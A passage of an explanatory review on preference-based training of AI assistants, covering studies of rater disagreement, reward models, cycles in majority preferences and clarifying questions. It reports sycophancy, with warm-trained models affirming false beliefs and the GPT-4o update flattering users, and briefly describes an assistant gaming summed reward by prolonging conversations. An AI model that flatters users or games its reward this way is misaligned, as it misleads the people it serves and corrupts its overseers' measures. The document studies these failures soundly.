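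The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points after statistical adjustment for differences between models and tasks. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, and to about 12 when the user said they were sad. The Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study (2026) includes an example in which a warm model was asked whether coughing helps during a heart attack and began by calling it "an interesting response". According to the same page, most models call the idea a hoax.

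Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to see whether warmth was really responsible:

- Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so training had not generally damaged them.
- Warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average rise in errors only to 7.0 points.
- Two models trained on the same conversations with cold, direct replies ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer.
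- System prompts that asked for warmth, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

The third check is the strongest because it differs from the main experiment only in the style of the replies. The title of the version published in 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, is more cautious than the preprint's. The weaker results from system prompts support that caution, and the trade-off may depend on how developers make a model warm. The five models also date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the trade-off better.

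These experiments measure only correctness, not whether users preferred the warm models. Naveed and Fain measured both approval and accuracy, but in separate tasks. A more convincing test would have the same people rate the same factual conversations, with tone and accuracy varied independently.

### Ratings at the time and later

People might enjoy a flattering conversation and regret it once they see the consequences, which an immediate rating can't reflect. For example, someone who sends an angry message on an assistant's advice may rate the conversation highly that evening and poorly a week later.

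In its first statement on the GPT‑4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, but within days of the full release, OpenAI concluded from usage data and feedback that something was wrong. The users after release were a much larger group that included different people, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

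The experiments don't settle the matter either, because Cheng and colleagues, like Naveed and Fain, collected their ratings right after the conversation. The question about using the assistant again comes closest to a long-term measure, and the affirming version did better on it, but participants were still only predicting what they would do, minutes after the chat.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may shift once they recognise the sycophancy. At the end of the live experiment, after collecting the ratings, they told participants whether they had talked to an agreeing or a disagreeing model. Asking for the ratings again then would have tested the idea with little extra effort. A follow-up some weeks later could also have shown whether people had apologised and whether they still thought the advice was good.

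People would plausibly rate bad advice lower in hindsight, but this is a guess until someone tests it. Some people may never learn that the advice was bad, especially if it left them more certain that they were right.

### When both can rise together

Engagement can also make an assistant more helpful. A correct answer doesn't help a user who stops reading halfway or feels too insulted to follow it. The program that answered "I don't know" to every question rarely said anything false, but it was useless. Developers who rewarded assistants only for avoiding errors would push them towards replies like that.

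Knowledge can make a chatbot more engaging. Roller and colleagues describe chatbots that could look up Wikipedia articles while discussing topics such as armadillos or ice cream. People rated those that wrote their own replies 26% more engaging on average than similar chatbots without the articles.

LaMDA improved on both counts as well. Thoppilan and colleagues trained it on human ratings of quality and safety, and taught it to look up facts and revise its drafts. Quality and groundedness both rose compared with the same model before this training. They also tested it in two roles, as Mount Everest answering questions about itself and as a music adviser. A reply counted as helpful only if it was correct and the user found it useful:

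| Role | Helpful before training | Helpful after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | 18% | 65% |
| Music adviser | 31% | 57% |

Both examples are old, and both began with chatbots that had much room to improve. When the untrained LaMDA was playing Mount Everest and was asked how tall it was, it refused rudely and gave no height. Fixing a reply like that makes it both more pleasant and more informative. The conflict is more likely to appear in assistants that are already fluent and polite, where a developer can still raise users' approval by making the assistant agree with them more. A recent assistant that became both warmer and more accurate would be better evidence that developers can avoid the trade-off.

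Evaluators can at least check correctness separately, so that users' approval doesn't make up for errors. Thoppilan and colleagues gave quality, safety and groundedness their own scores, partly because a low score on one of them showed what to fix. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block a release over problems such as hallucination or deception, even when users' ratings looked good.

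A separate check on whether a reply is correct needs a reference answer, which some questions lack. A search can settle how tall Everest is, but no reference work records who was at fault in a quarrel between flatmates. To judge assistants' answers to such questions, Cheng and colleagues had to rely on the verdicts of Reddit users, which are also people's opinions.

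## Why raters disagree and what averaging hides

People who read the same reply often rate it differently, and developers usually respond by averaging the ratings or taking a majority vote. Whether that is sensible depends on why the raters differ. Suppose a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One assistant answers in 53 words and another in 356. Two raters may pick different winners for at least three reasons:

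- One of them was careless and would choose the other reply on a second look.
- The instructions didn't say whether to reward detail or brevity, so each rater guessed.
- They want different things. One wants a quick answer, the other wants the reasons, and both would choose the same way tomorrow.

Averaging works well against careless mistakes. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Better instructions reduce guessing. But when raters disagree because they want different things, there is no mistake to correct. If 60% of users prefer the long answer, adding raters only makes the long answer more likely to win the vote, and the winning label doesn't record what the other 40% preferred.

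In practice, these causes are hard to tell apart. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, culture, expertise and the design of the rating screen among the things that change people's choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some labels come from people who have no underlying preference. Asking the same raters again, and giving some of them clearer instructions, would separate many of these cases, but the main studies of disagreement haven't done this.

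*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sorts the labels without asking raters again, discarding logically inconsistent ones as errors and treating the rest as honest differences of opinion. For example, one rater may call two replies "good" and "normal" while another calls them "good" and "bad". They disagree about how good the second reply is, but both rank the first one higher.

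### Agreement depends on the question

In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) had language specialists read 600 conversations between chatbots and simulated users and mark eight kinds of fault. Four of the six languages had two raters each, and the table averages the results for those four. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance much as kappa does, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

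| Fault | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | 95% | 0.80 |
| Unsafe content | 96% | 0.65 |
| Lack of common sense | 96% | 0.56 |
| Unintelligible reply | 88% | 0.51 |
| Lack of empathy | 93% | 0.45 |
| Incoherence | 80% | 0.42 |
| Irrelevance | 83% | 0.35 |
| Repetition | 83% | 0.34 |

Raw agreement overstates how reliably raters identify the rarer faults, because two raters who leave most conversations unflagged will usually match by chance. So 93% agreement on empathy corresponds to an alpha of only 0.45.

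Raters agree most about false statements, as measured by alpha, probably because Mendonça and colleagues let them look facts up. Raters cannot look up how much repetition is too much. In a debriefing, several raters attributed their disagreements to personal opinion. This is evidence against carelessness as the cause, although people may be reluctant to admit carelessness in an interview.

Raters can also disagree because they lack information. In *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)*, Irfan, Miniota and colleagues (2024) asked three researchers to judge from video how much 25 older adults enjoyed talking to a robot. Even after the researchers spent four hours agreeing on how to rate three example videos, their intraclass correlation for individual turns was only 0.47. This means that roughly 47% of the variation in ratings came from differences between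 the turns rather than from the raters.

When one participant laughed, one rater gave the turn a 5 for enjoyment, while the other two took the laughter for frustration and gave it a 2 and a 3. They disagreed about what the participant felt, which they couldn't see, rather than about what makes a conversation enjoyable. Excluding the first rater, who was more generous overall, raised the correlation between raters to 0.74, but this doesn't show that the remaining two were right. The three raters' overall scores correlated at only 0.36 with the participants' own ratings, which was not statistically significant in such a small group.

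In some tests, the split between raters is the result. In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) asked two crowdworkers whether each speaker in a conversation was a human or a bot. When at least one rater called BlenderBot human, both did in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for real people and 29% for the weakest bot. Deriu and colleagues argue that a bot that fools one rater in two has done better than one that fools nobody. A single number works well for measuring how often people are fooled, but less well for deciding which reply to give a particular person.

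### Psychiatrists with a shared rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested the expectation that experts agree more than crowdworkers, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Three certified psychiatrists practised with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, then rated 360 replies that four language models had written to invented messages about mental health. They scored eight qualities of each reply from 1 to 5.

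The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly the reply states the limits of an AI system) to 0.30 for active listening. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. The correlation for correctness, which in this rubric meant agreement with clinical evidence, was only 0.20. The psychiatrists differed most over replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least over replies about ADHD.

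Averaging the ratings for boundaries hides a disagreement about what a high grade requires. One psychiatrist, whom the study calls C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A colleague, A, gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, C said that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. For A, it was enough that the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which reflects neither standard.

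Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different clinical philosophies and had not misunderstood the task. The interviews support this, but the rubric could have specified whether a reply needs the explicit reminder. Whoever wrote the rubric would then have made that decision, and A and C would probably have given similar ratings while still disagreeing about what a good reply contains.

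The low correlations also need careful interpretation, because C scored boundaries almost uniformly, which left little variation for the other raters' scores to match. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study can't measure how consistently each would rate the same reply. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent the whole profession.

Raters disagreed partly because they saw too little of the conversation. One psychiatrist pointed out that raters of a single reply have to imagine the person receiving it, "but I might imagine a different person than you do". Earlier messages from the user would give raters a better idea of that person, but wouldn't settle whether a reply needs the reminder.

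### What divides raters of everyday replies

Most requests to assistants are less serious, but raters still often disagree about the replies. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets that had previously included only combined labels. They counted a pair of replies as divided if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference.

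| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of replies | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Task | Choose the better reply, slightly or significantly, or call a tie | Rate the helpfulness of each reply from 1 to 5 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Divided pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so developers who used it never saw them.

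Zhang and colleagues then read samples of divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
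| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One reply refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the assistant can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Errors or invented content | 14% | 24% |

An ambiguous request can divide raters who want the same qualities in a reply. One user asked for an imitation of database software, writing "Pretend you are a postgresql server". In one reply, the assistant described itself as robust and scalable. In the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Which reply is better depends on which one the user wanted, and the rest of the conversation might show that.

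Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. Given the table, carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask the raters. This was difficult even for trained readers: when three members of the team labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. The categories also don't separate taste from unclear instructions. A rule such as "if both replies are complete, choose the shorter" would settle many disputes about length without changing anyone's preferences.

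### How reward models score divided pairs

A reward model that recognised a divided pair should give its two replies similar scores. Zhang and colleagues checked this on 500 pairs from each dataset that their models had not seen in training. One model had learned to predict the combined helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. Its average score gaps were:

| Raters' judgments | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better reply | 1.57 |
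| Had strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Divided in any way | 1.22 |
| Mostly called a tie | 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues say that the gaps on divided pairs resemble those on agreed pairs. For this model, that description fits strongly divided pairs best, since the gap for all divided pairs taken together is halfway between the gap for agreed pairs and the gap for ties.

The other test was whether a small gap at least signals that people disagree. Its score is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair that isn't divided, so guessing would score 0.5. All the ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, including two large ones trained by other teams. Training on every rater's label instead of the combined one didn't help. It shrank the gaps on both divided and agreed pairs.

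An LLM judge had the same problem. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 74% of the pairs that divided raters and 73% of the pairs where raters agreed on the better reply, but for only 43% of ties. So the judge can detect to some extent when two replies are similar in quality, but not when they split opinion.

### Two populations with the same score

Even a perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model would lose this information. Suppose that 60% of all choices between replies A and B are for A. The model then fits a gap of

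r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Two very different populations could produce a 60/40 split between A and B. In one, 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. In the other, everyone is mildly unsure and chooses A six times out of ten.

| | Two firm camps | Everyone mildly unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for A | 60% | 60% |
| Fitted score gap | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Two different people make the same choice | 52% | 52% |
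| One person makes the same choice twice | 100% | 52% |

Adding more raters or measuring how often they agree wouldn't reveal the difference. A developer would need to ask the same people more than once or compare their choices between similar replies. Both require a record of who gave each label.

The difference matters once training begins. Under the formula given earlier for the best trade-off between reward and drift, an assistant that was equally likely to give either reply before training with β = 0.25 would give reply A about 84% of the time afterward. This harms users very little if everyone is mildly unsure, but if there are two camps, the 40% of users who would always reject reply A usually get it.

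### Predicting a distribution of scores

One repair is to have the reward model predict how widely people's opinions of a reply vary. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that gives each reply a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between two replies, D = r(A) − r(B), then has the mean μ(A) − μ(B) and the variance

σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

Here ρ is larger when more raters called the pair a tie, since people who find two replies alike tend to score them alike. The model then converts D into a rating. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything higher as a strong preference for A. Likewise, a difference from −1.5 to −0.5 counts as a slight preference for B, and anything lower as a strong preference for B. Training adjusts the means and deviations until the predicted share of each rating matches the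 share of raters who gave it.

Suppose the mean difference is 0.4 in A's favour. The predictions depend heavily on the standard deviation of D:

| Standard deviation | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 41% | 54% | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 29% | 19% | 19% | 16% | 17% |

An ordinary reward model would give both cases the same gap. The method can distinguish them only because raters recorded how strong their preferences were, not just which option they preferred.

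Zhang and colleagues also tried a model that predicts the share of raters who will give a reply each score from 1 to 5. It treats a reply as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the reply that raters chose, and how well it detected pairs that divided raters, on the scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | Correct choice, MultiPref | Correct choice, HelpSteer2 | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
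|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 66% | 68% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Mean and deviation | 66% | 68% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Share of each rating | – | 66% | – | 0.65 |

Predicting a mean and a deviation did not reduce accuracy, while predicting the ratings reduced it by about two percentage points. But the models are still weak at detecting disagreement. The best one scored 0.65, which means it would rank a pair that raters disagreed on below one they agreed on about a third of the time.

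The mean-and-deviation model also assumes a bell curve, which can be wide but has only one peak, so it can't show raters split into two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that ratings of the same item often form clusters or opposite poles. Its reward model can predict several peaks, and did so more often when raters disagreed more.

Training also requires several ratings of each pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) used four such public datasets, each with about 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons. A developer with a fixed budget who wants four ratings per pair can cover only a quarter as many pairs as with one rating each. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the trained model to find divisive examples elsewhere. This would be cheaper than collecting more ratings, but with detection this weak, the model would miss many divisive examples.

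A predicted distribution of ratings can show a tradeoff between replies, but someone also has to decide how the assistant should choose between them. Suppose 60% of people would rate reply A a 5 and the rest would rate it a 1, while everyone would rate reply B a 3. A has the higher average, at 3.4, but a developer who cares most about avoiding very bad experiences would choose B.

### Modelling groups or individuals

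If each user's group were known, the assistant could give A to the first group and B to the second. The average rating would then be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, compared with 3.4 when everyone gets A.

To do this, developers record who gave each rating, then fit either a separate reward model for each group or one model that also takes a description of the person as input. When a new user arrives, the system estimates their preferences from past ratings or messages and scores the candidate replies accordingly. If it can't identify the user's group, it needs a single rule for everyone. MaxMin-RLHF favours the worst-off group, so it would choose B in this example.

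Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on personalised reward models relied on simulated disagreements, in which researchers decided what users disagreed about and how often. These tests show that a model can recover a division that researchers built into the data, but people's real preferences may not divide as clearly.

The study of 90 people's Chinese conversations, described earlier, did use real ratings. Giving the LLM judge a user's past ratings helped it a good deal, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

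*Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes a larger source of real preferences called PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. It also warns that methods designed for diverse preferences may still reduce several acceptable replies to one target.

Personalisation also has problems. A new user has no history, and someone has to decide which groups to model. Rare groups provide little data, so their reward models will be less reliable. A system that learns each user's preferences may also learn which users like being told they are right. Users who rate flattering advice highly would then get more of it, and that advice would receive a high personalised score.

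Knowing where people will use an assistant helps in deciding how to weight raters who disagree. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a crisis line could give more weight to experts whose clinical approach suits its work. Developers of a general assistant can't choose such weights in advance, because the next user may be in danger or just curious about ways to cope with stress.

### When majorities form a cycle

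Groups can also have preferences that no set of scores can represent, even when every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three raters rank three replies:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Scores that followed these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Each reply wins three of its six comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, even though the raters split two to one on each. Collecting more ratings from people with the same rankings would not change the scores.

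This is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences only if they contain no such cycle. It also proves that, with at least three raters whose rankings are partly random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible replies grows.

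With three replies and three raters who rank them at random, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or about 6%. The chance grows with the number of replies because a cycle among any of them counts. But a cycle among three nearly identical replies does little harm, and the theorem doesn't show how often cycles occur among replies that differ in ways users care about. Measuring that would take many complete rankings by real people.

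Nash learning from human feedback fixes this by comparing replies instead of scoring each one separately. A model takes two replies and predicts the chance that people will prefer the first. It can therefore predict a 67% chance each for A over B, B over C and C over A. In training, two copies of the assistant each try to write the reply that people would prefer to the other's. Training aims for a point where neither copy can do better by changing its behaviour.

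In the example, an assistant reaches that point by giving each reply a third of the time. An assistant that always gave A would lose to C in two comparisons out of three. Against the even mixture, any reply wins half the time, because it ties with itself, wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one of the other replies, and wins one-third with the other: (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 1/2.

This doesn't protect minorities in general. Liu and colleagues prove that the solution mixes replies only if no single reply beats all the others by a majority. If there are just two replies and raters split 60/40 in favor of A, the assistant would always give A unless a penalty for drifting held it back. Nash learning therefore handles cycles in preferences but doesn't solve the problem of two camps. Even when it produces a mixture, each user gets a reply drawn at random from it rather than one chosen to suit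 them.

Comparing pairs is also less convenient. Scoring ten candidate replies takes ten predictions from a reward model, but comparing each with every other takes 45. Winning a comparison also shows only that a reply is better than the other one, not that it is good. Liu and colleagues' results are mathematical, so they don't show how well such methods train an assistant. The same question arises with training on whole conversations.

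### Better instructions and sensible defaults

Developers may not need any of these methods if most disagreement comes from vague questions. Some well-specified tasks produce high agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how researchers report agreement, singles out a project in which pairs of raters checked 812 web tasks for faults such as ambiguous wording and reached a kappa of 0.83. The review also points out that these raters were auditing a benchmark, not judging an assistant's performance.

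In *PsychAgent* (2026), two people rated an AI counsellor and gave exactly the same score 74% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.68. They agreed much more than the raters in Jafari and colleagues' mental health study, so low agreement is not inevitable in this field. The two studies used different scales, replies and measures, so we can't attribute the gap to instructions alone.

Agreement also depends on what raters are reading. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), two clinical experts rated short patient descriptions written by a language model. They agreed almost perfectly on concrete items such as diagnostic criteria. Their agreement on more interpretive items was between 0.82 and 0.95 when the model had worked from a full psychological account of the case. Without that account, it fell to 0.43 for one item and 0.54 for another. The raters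 and the questions were the same, so much of the difference must have come from the clarity of the text.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have made their psychiatrists agree in a useful way. They argue that if long discussions lead experts to adopt a common view, the ratings measure conformity rather than independent judgment. The worry is reasonable, but they didn't test it. A fair test would give some raters brief instructions and others detailed ones, then compare both groups' ratings with those of the users who had asked the questions. If raters with detailed instructions agreed more with each other but no more with the users, they would only have learned to apply a rule.

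Even when people's preferences really differ, an assistant that knows nothing about a new user has to give some reply, and the one most people prefer is often a reasonable default. A wrong default about length does little damage because the user can ask for a shorter answer. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' samples. A wrong default for someone who mentions suicide is much harder to correct, which is why Jafari and colleagues recommend more cautious replies or human review where experts disagree strongly.

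The assistant can also ask the user what they want, but an evaluator may mark it down for asking. Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of reply to ambiguous requests. An LLM judge gave replies that covered several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, and replies that asked for clarification 6.94. Covering several interpretations may sometimes be better, but the judge scored the clarifying question without seeing what the assistant would have done with the answer.

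## What single-turn preference scores leave out of training

If raters score a clarifying question as soon as it appears, a reward model trained on their scores cannot learn whether the question helped. The same is true of any reply whose benefit comes later, such as a hint that lets a student solve the next exercise alone.

### How preference pairs are built

Bai and colleagues collected their helpfulness data in live conversations. A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two replies, picked the more helpful one and continued the conversation from that reply. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, typically about four per conversation, or roughly 11,000 conversations. The crowdworker chose before writing the next message, and the rejected reply got no continuation. So the data record which reply looked better at each point, but not how the conversation would have gone after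 the other one.

Later datasets have longer contexts but still compare only the last reply. Wang and colleagues' conversations average 3.5 turns of context, and both candidate replies follow the same context. The user's messages come from real chats, but they replaced the assistant's earlier replies with ones from other models to avoid using text from ChatGPT. A user's follow-up may therefore refer to something no longer in the conversation.

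Some developers collect much of their data without raters. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model of that name, whose training data includes many pairs in which the preferred reply comes from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. Only 10,000 of the 259,922 preference prompts, about 4%, are in the multi-turn category, and those pairs also differ only in the last reply. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes another open model, whose developers split each conversation into one sample per assistant turn, with the full history up to that turn. A conversation with ten replies becomes ten samples, none of which connects an early reply with how the conversation ended.

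This seems to be the usual pattern in public data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, observe that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs or of longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. The requests also lean towards questions that one reply can answer. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, sorted the requests in four general datasets and found that 37% to 51% asked for information. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each typically made up 2% to 6%. They add that most developers of leading models don't disclose their preference pairs, so the data behind ChatGPT or Claude may differ.

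### The score now and the value later

In standard preference training, the assistant learns to give the reply y with the highest score r(c, y) in context c, and nothing after that reply counts. In a real conversation, the reply affects what the user says next and what the assistant can do afterwards. The value of a reply takes this into account:

Q(c, y) = the expected worth of the whole conversation if the assistant gives reply y in context c and then carries on in its usual way

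If each turn earns its own reward, the value splits into a part for now and a part for later:

Q(c, y) = r(c, y) + γ × E[V(c′)]

Here c′ is the context after the user responds, V(c′) is the expected worth of the rest of the conversation, and E averages over the user's possible replies. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later turns. They count fully when γ = 1 and not at all when γ = 0, which leaves only the immediate reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that developers of assistants like ChatGPT have in effect set γ to 0, even though the conversations continue after each response.

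Judging a reply by itself can give a different result from judging it by how the conversation turns out. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a seller who opens with too high a price. The offer looks bad by itself, but it may be a good first step in a negotiation that ends in a higher sale price.

### When to ask a clarifying question

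Suppose a user asks how long a football match lasts. The answer is 90 minutes for soccer, but 60 minutes of playing time for American football. The assistant can guess which sport the user means, and is right with probability p, or it can ask. Let a right guess be worth 1, and a wrong guess that the user has to correct 0.5. Asking first is worth 0.9, because the user gets the right answer but has to send another message. The values are

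Q(guess) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5p

Q(ask) = 0.9

At p = 0.6, guessing is worth 0.8, so asking is better. The two are equal at p = 0.8, and guessing is better above that, so the assistant should not be trained to always ask or to never ask.

The break-even point also depends on how much harm a wrong guess does. If a wrong guess is worth w, it lies at

p = (0.9 − w) / (1 − w)

When a mistake is easy to correct and w is 0.8, the assistant should guess whenever it is more than 50% sure. When a mistake, such as deleting the wrong files, makes the conversation worthless, w is 0 and the assistant should ask unless it is more than 90% sure.

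A rater who sees only the next reply has to compare a complete answer with a clarifying question that doesn't yet give the user an answer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this biases raters towards complete but presumptuous answers. A rater who interprets "football" the same way as the assistant may not notice that the word is ambiguous. To judge the clarifying question fairly, the rater would have to imagine the user's answer and then the assistant's next reply, which Lang and colleagues consider very hard.

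Counting votes can add to the bias, even if raters value the question correctly. Suppose p is 0.6 and each rater judges the replies as if they were the user, with one of the two sports in mind. For 60% of them, the guess is right and worth 1, so they prefer it to a question worth 0.9. The other 40% get a wrong guess worth 0.5 and prefer the question. The guess wins the vote and so gets the higher score. Counting votes leaves out the size of each preference, and here the majority gains only 0.1 each from the guess while the minority loses 0.4 each. Averaging the raters' values instead would correctly rank the question higher, at 0.9 against 0.8.

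### If raters could judge the value

All this leaves open a good defence of single-turn comparisons. Suppose raters could estimate the average value of each reply accurately, and chose between replies on that basis:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Q(c, A) − Q(c, B))

The scores that best fit the raters' choices would then equal Q, apart from a constant in each context that doesn't affect the order of the replies. An assistant that gave the highest-scoring reply at every turn would be choosing what is best for the whole conversation, so comparing single replies and giving each a single score would be enough. The problem with the clarifying question would come from what raters don't know rather than from the use of a single number.

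Knox and colleagues work this out with a quantity called the optimal advantage:

A(c, y) = Q(c, y) − V(c)

Here V(c) is the value of giving the best available reply and continuing in the best possible way afterwards. In the football example with p = 0.6, asking has an advantage of 0 and guessing has an advantage of −0.1. If people's preferences already reflect advantage, a reward model trained on them predicts long-term value, even if its developer thinks it predicts immediate reward. Knox and colleagues propose that this explains why learning from preferences works as well as it does. An earlier paper, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), found that advantage fitted people's choices better than the sum of the rewards they saw.

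Neither paper tested whether people rate chatbot replies this way. The experiments by Knox and colleagues used preferences generated by a program, and the earlier paper left tests with deep learning to future work. The assumption also looks doubtful for clarifying questions, because the rater would have to predict two more messages.

Even accurate value scores can mislead training when they are added up across turns. A Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between scores, so the best reply in each context might score 0.5 even though its advantage is 0. This offset does no harm if the assistant picks the best reply one turn at a time. But if a developer trains it to maximise the sum of its scores, every extra turn adds another 0.5, so the assistant can raise its total by prolonging the conversation. Knox and colleagues describe a similar failure in tasks where an agent can return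 to an earlier state and collect the same reward again.

A more basic weakness of the defence is that Q depends on what the assistant does later, which training changes. Suppose an early version of the assistant often ignores the answers to its own questions, so asking is worth only 0.7. Raters who know this correctly prefer the guess, which is worth 0.8. More training then teaches the assistant to use the answers, which raises the value of asking to 0.9. The stored comparisons still favour guessing, even though they were correct when the raters made them.

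Raters may also make the opposite error and overrate the question because they imagine an ideal follow-up that the assistant can't deliver. Since assistants do much worse when they receive information over several turns, the gap between the imagined follow-up and the real one could be large.

Fresh comparisons help with this. Bai and colleagues retrained their models about weekly during the last part of data collection, so crowdworkers judged replies from recent versions. But many developers reuse comparisons of other models' replies, and Wang and colleagues drew theirs from 17 models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) formally splits the damage from a poor reply into a local part, which ordinary preference training covers, and a long-term part, which depends on how far the rest of the conversation strays from the best possible course.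 It also warns that a common assumption in preference learning fails when the data come from a mix of models.

Even a well-informed rater can choose only from the replies offered. If both replies rely on a guess about what the user wants, the comparison can't show that asking the user would have been better.

### What happens to questions in preference training

Speakers normally check that they understand each other as they talk. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured three ways of doing this: clarifying what someone meant, asking a follow-up question and acknowledging what the other person said. They took conversations between people in emotional support, teaching and persuasion. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, a model wrote its own message from the same conversation history, and GPT-4 labelled both the human's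 message and the model's.

In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked a follow-up question in 28% of their messages, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5. The supporters asked for clarification in 3% of messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. In the teaching conversations, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers, but it asked for clarification in only 0.6% of messages, compared with 3.8% for the teachers.

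To see whether training caused the gap, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it along the way. It first learned from example conversations, which had no clear effect. It then learned from preference pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant on the pairs themselves. DPO uses the same penalty as a Bradley–Terry model, but in place of a reward model's score it uses

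r(c, y) = β × ln(π(y | c) / π₀(y | c))

where π is the probability that the assistant being trained gives the reply, and π₀ is the same probability before this stage. The formula contains only the reply and the context before it, so it has no term for what the user does next.

The longer the DPO training went on, the less the model agreed with people about where to clarify, follow up or acknowledge. The correlations between training steps and agreement ranged from −0.70 to −0.89. How often the model did these things is a different matter:

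| Share of messages in emotional support | People | Mistral before DPO | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarification | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

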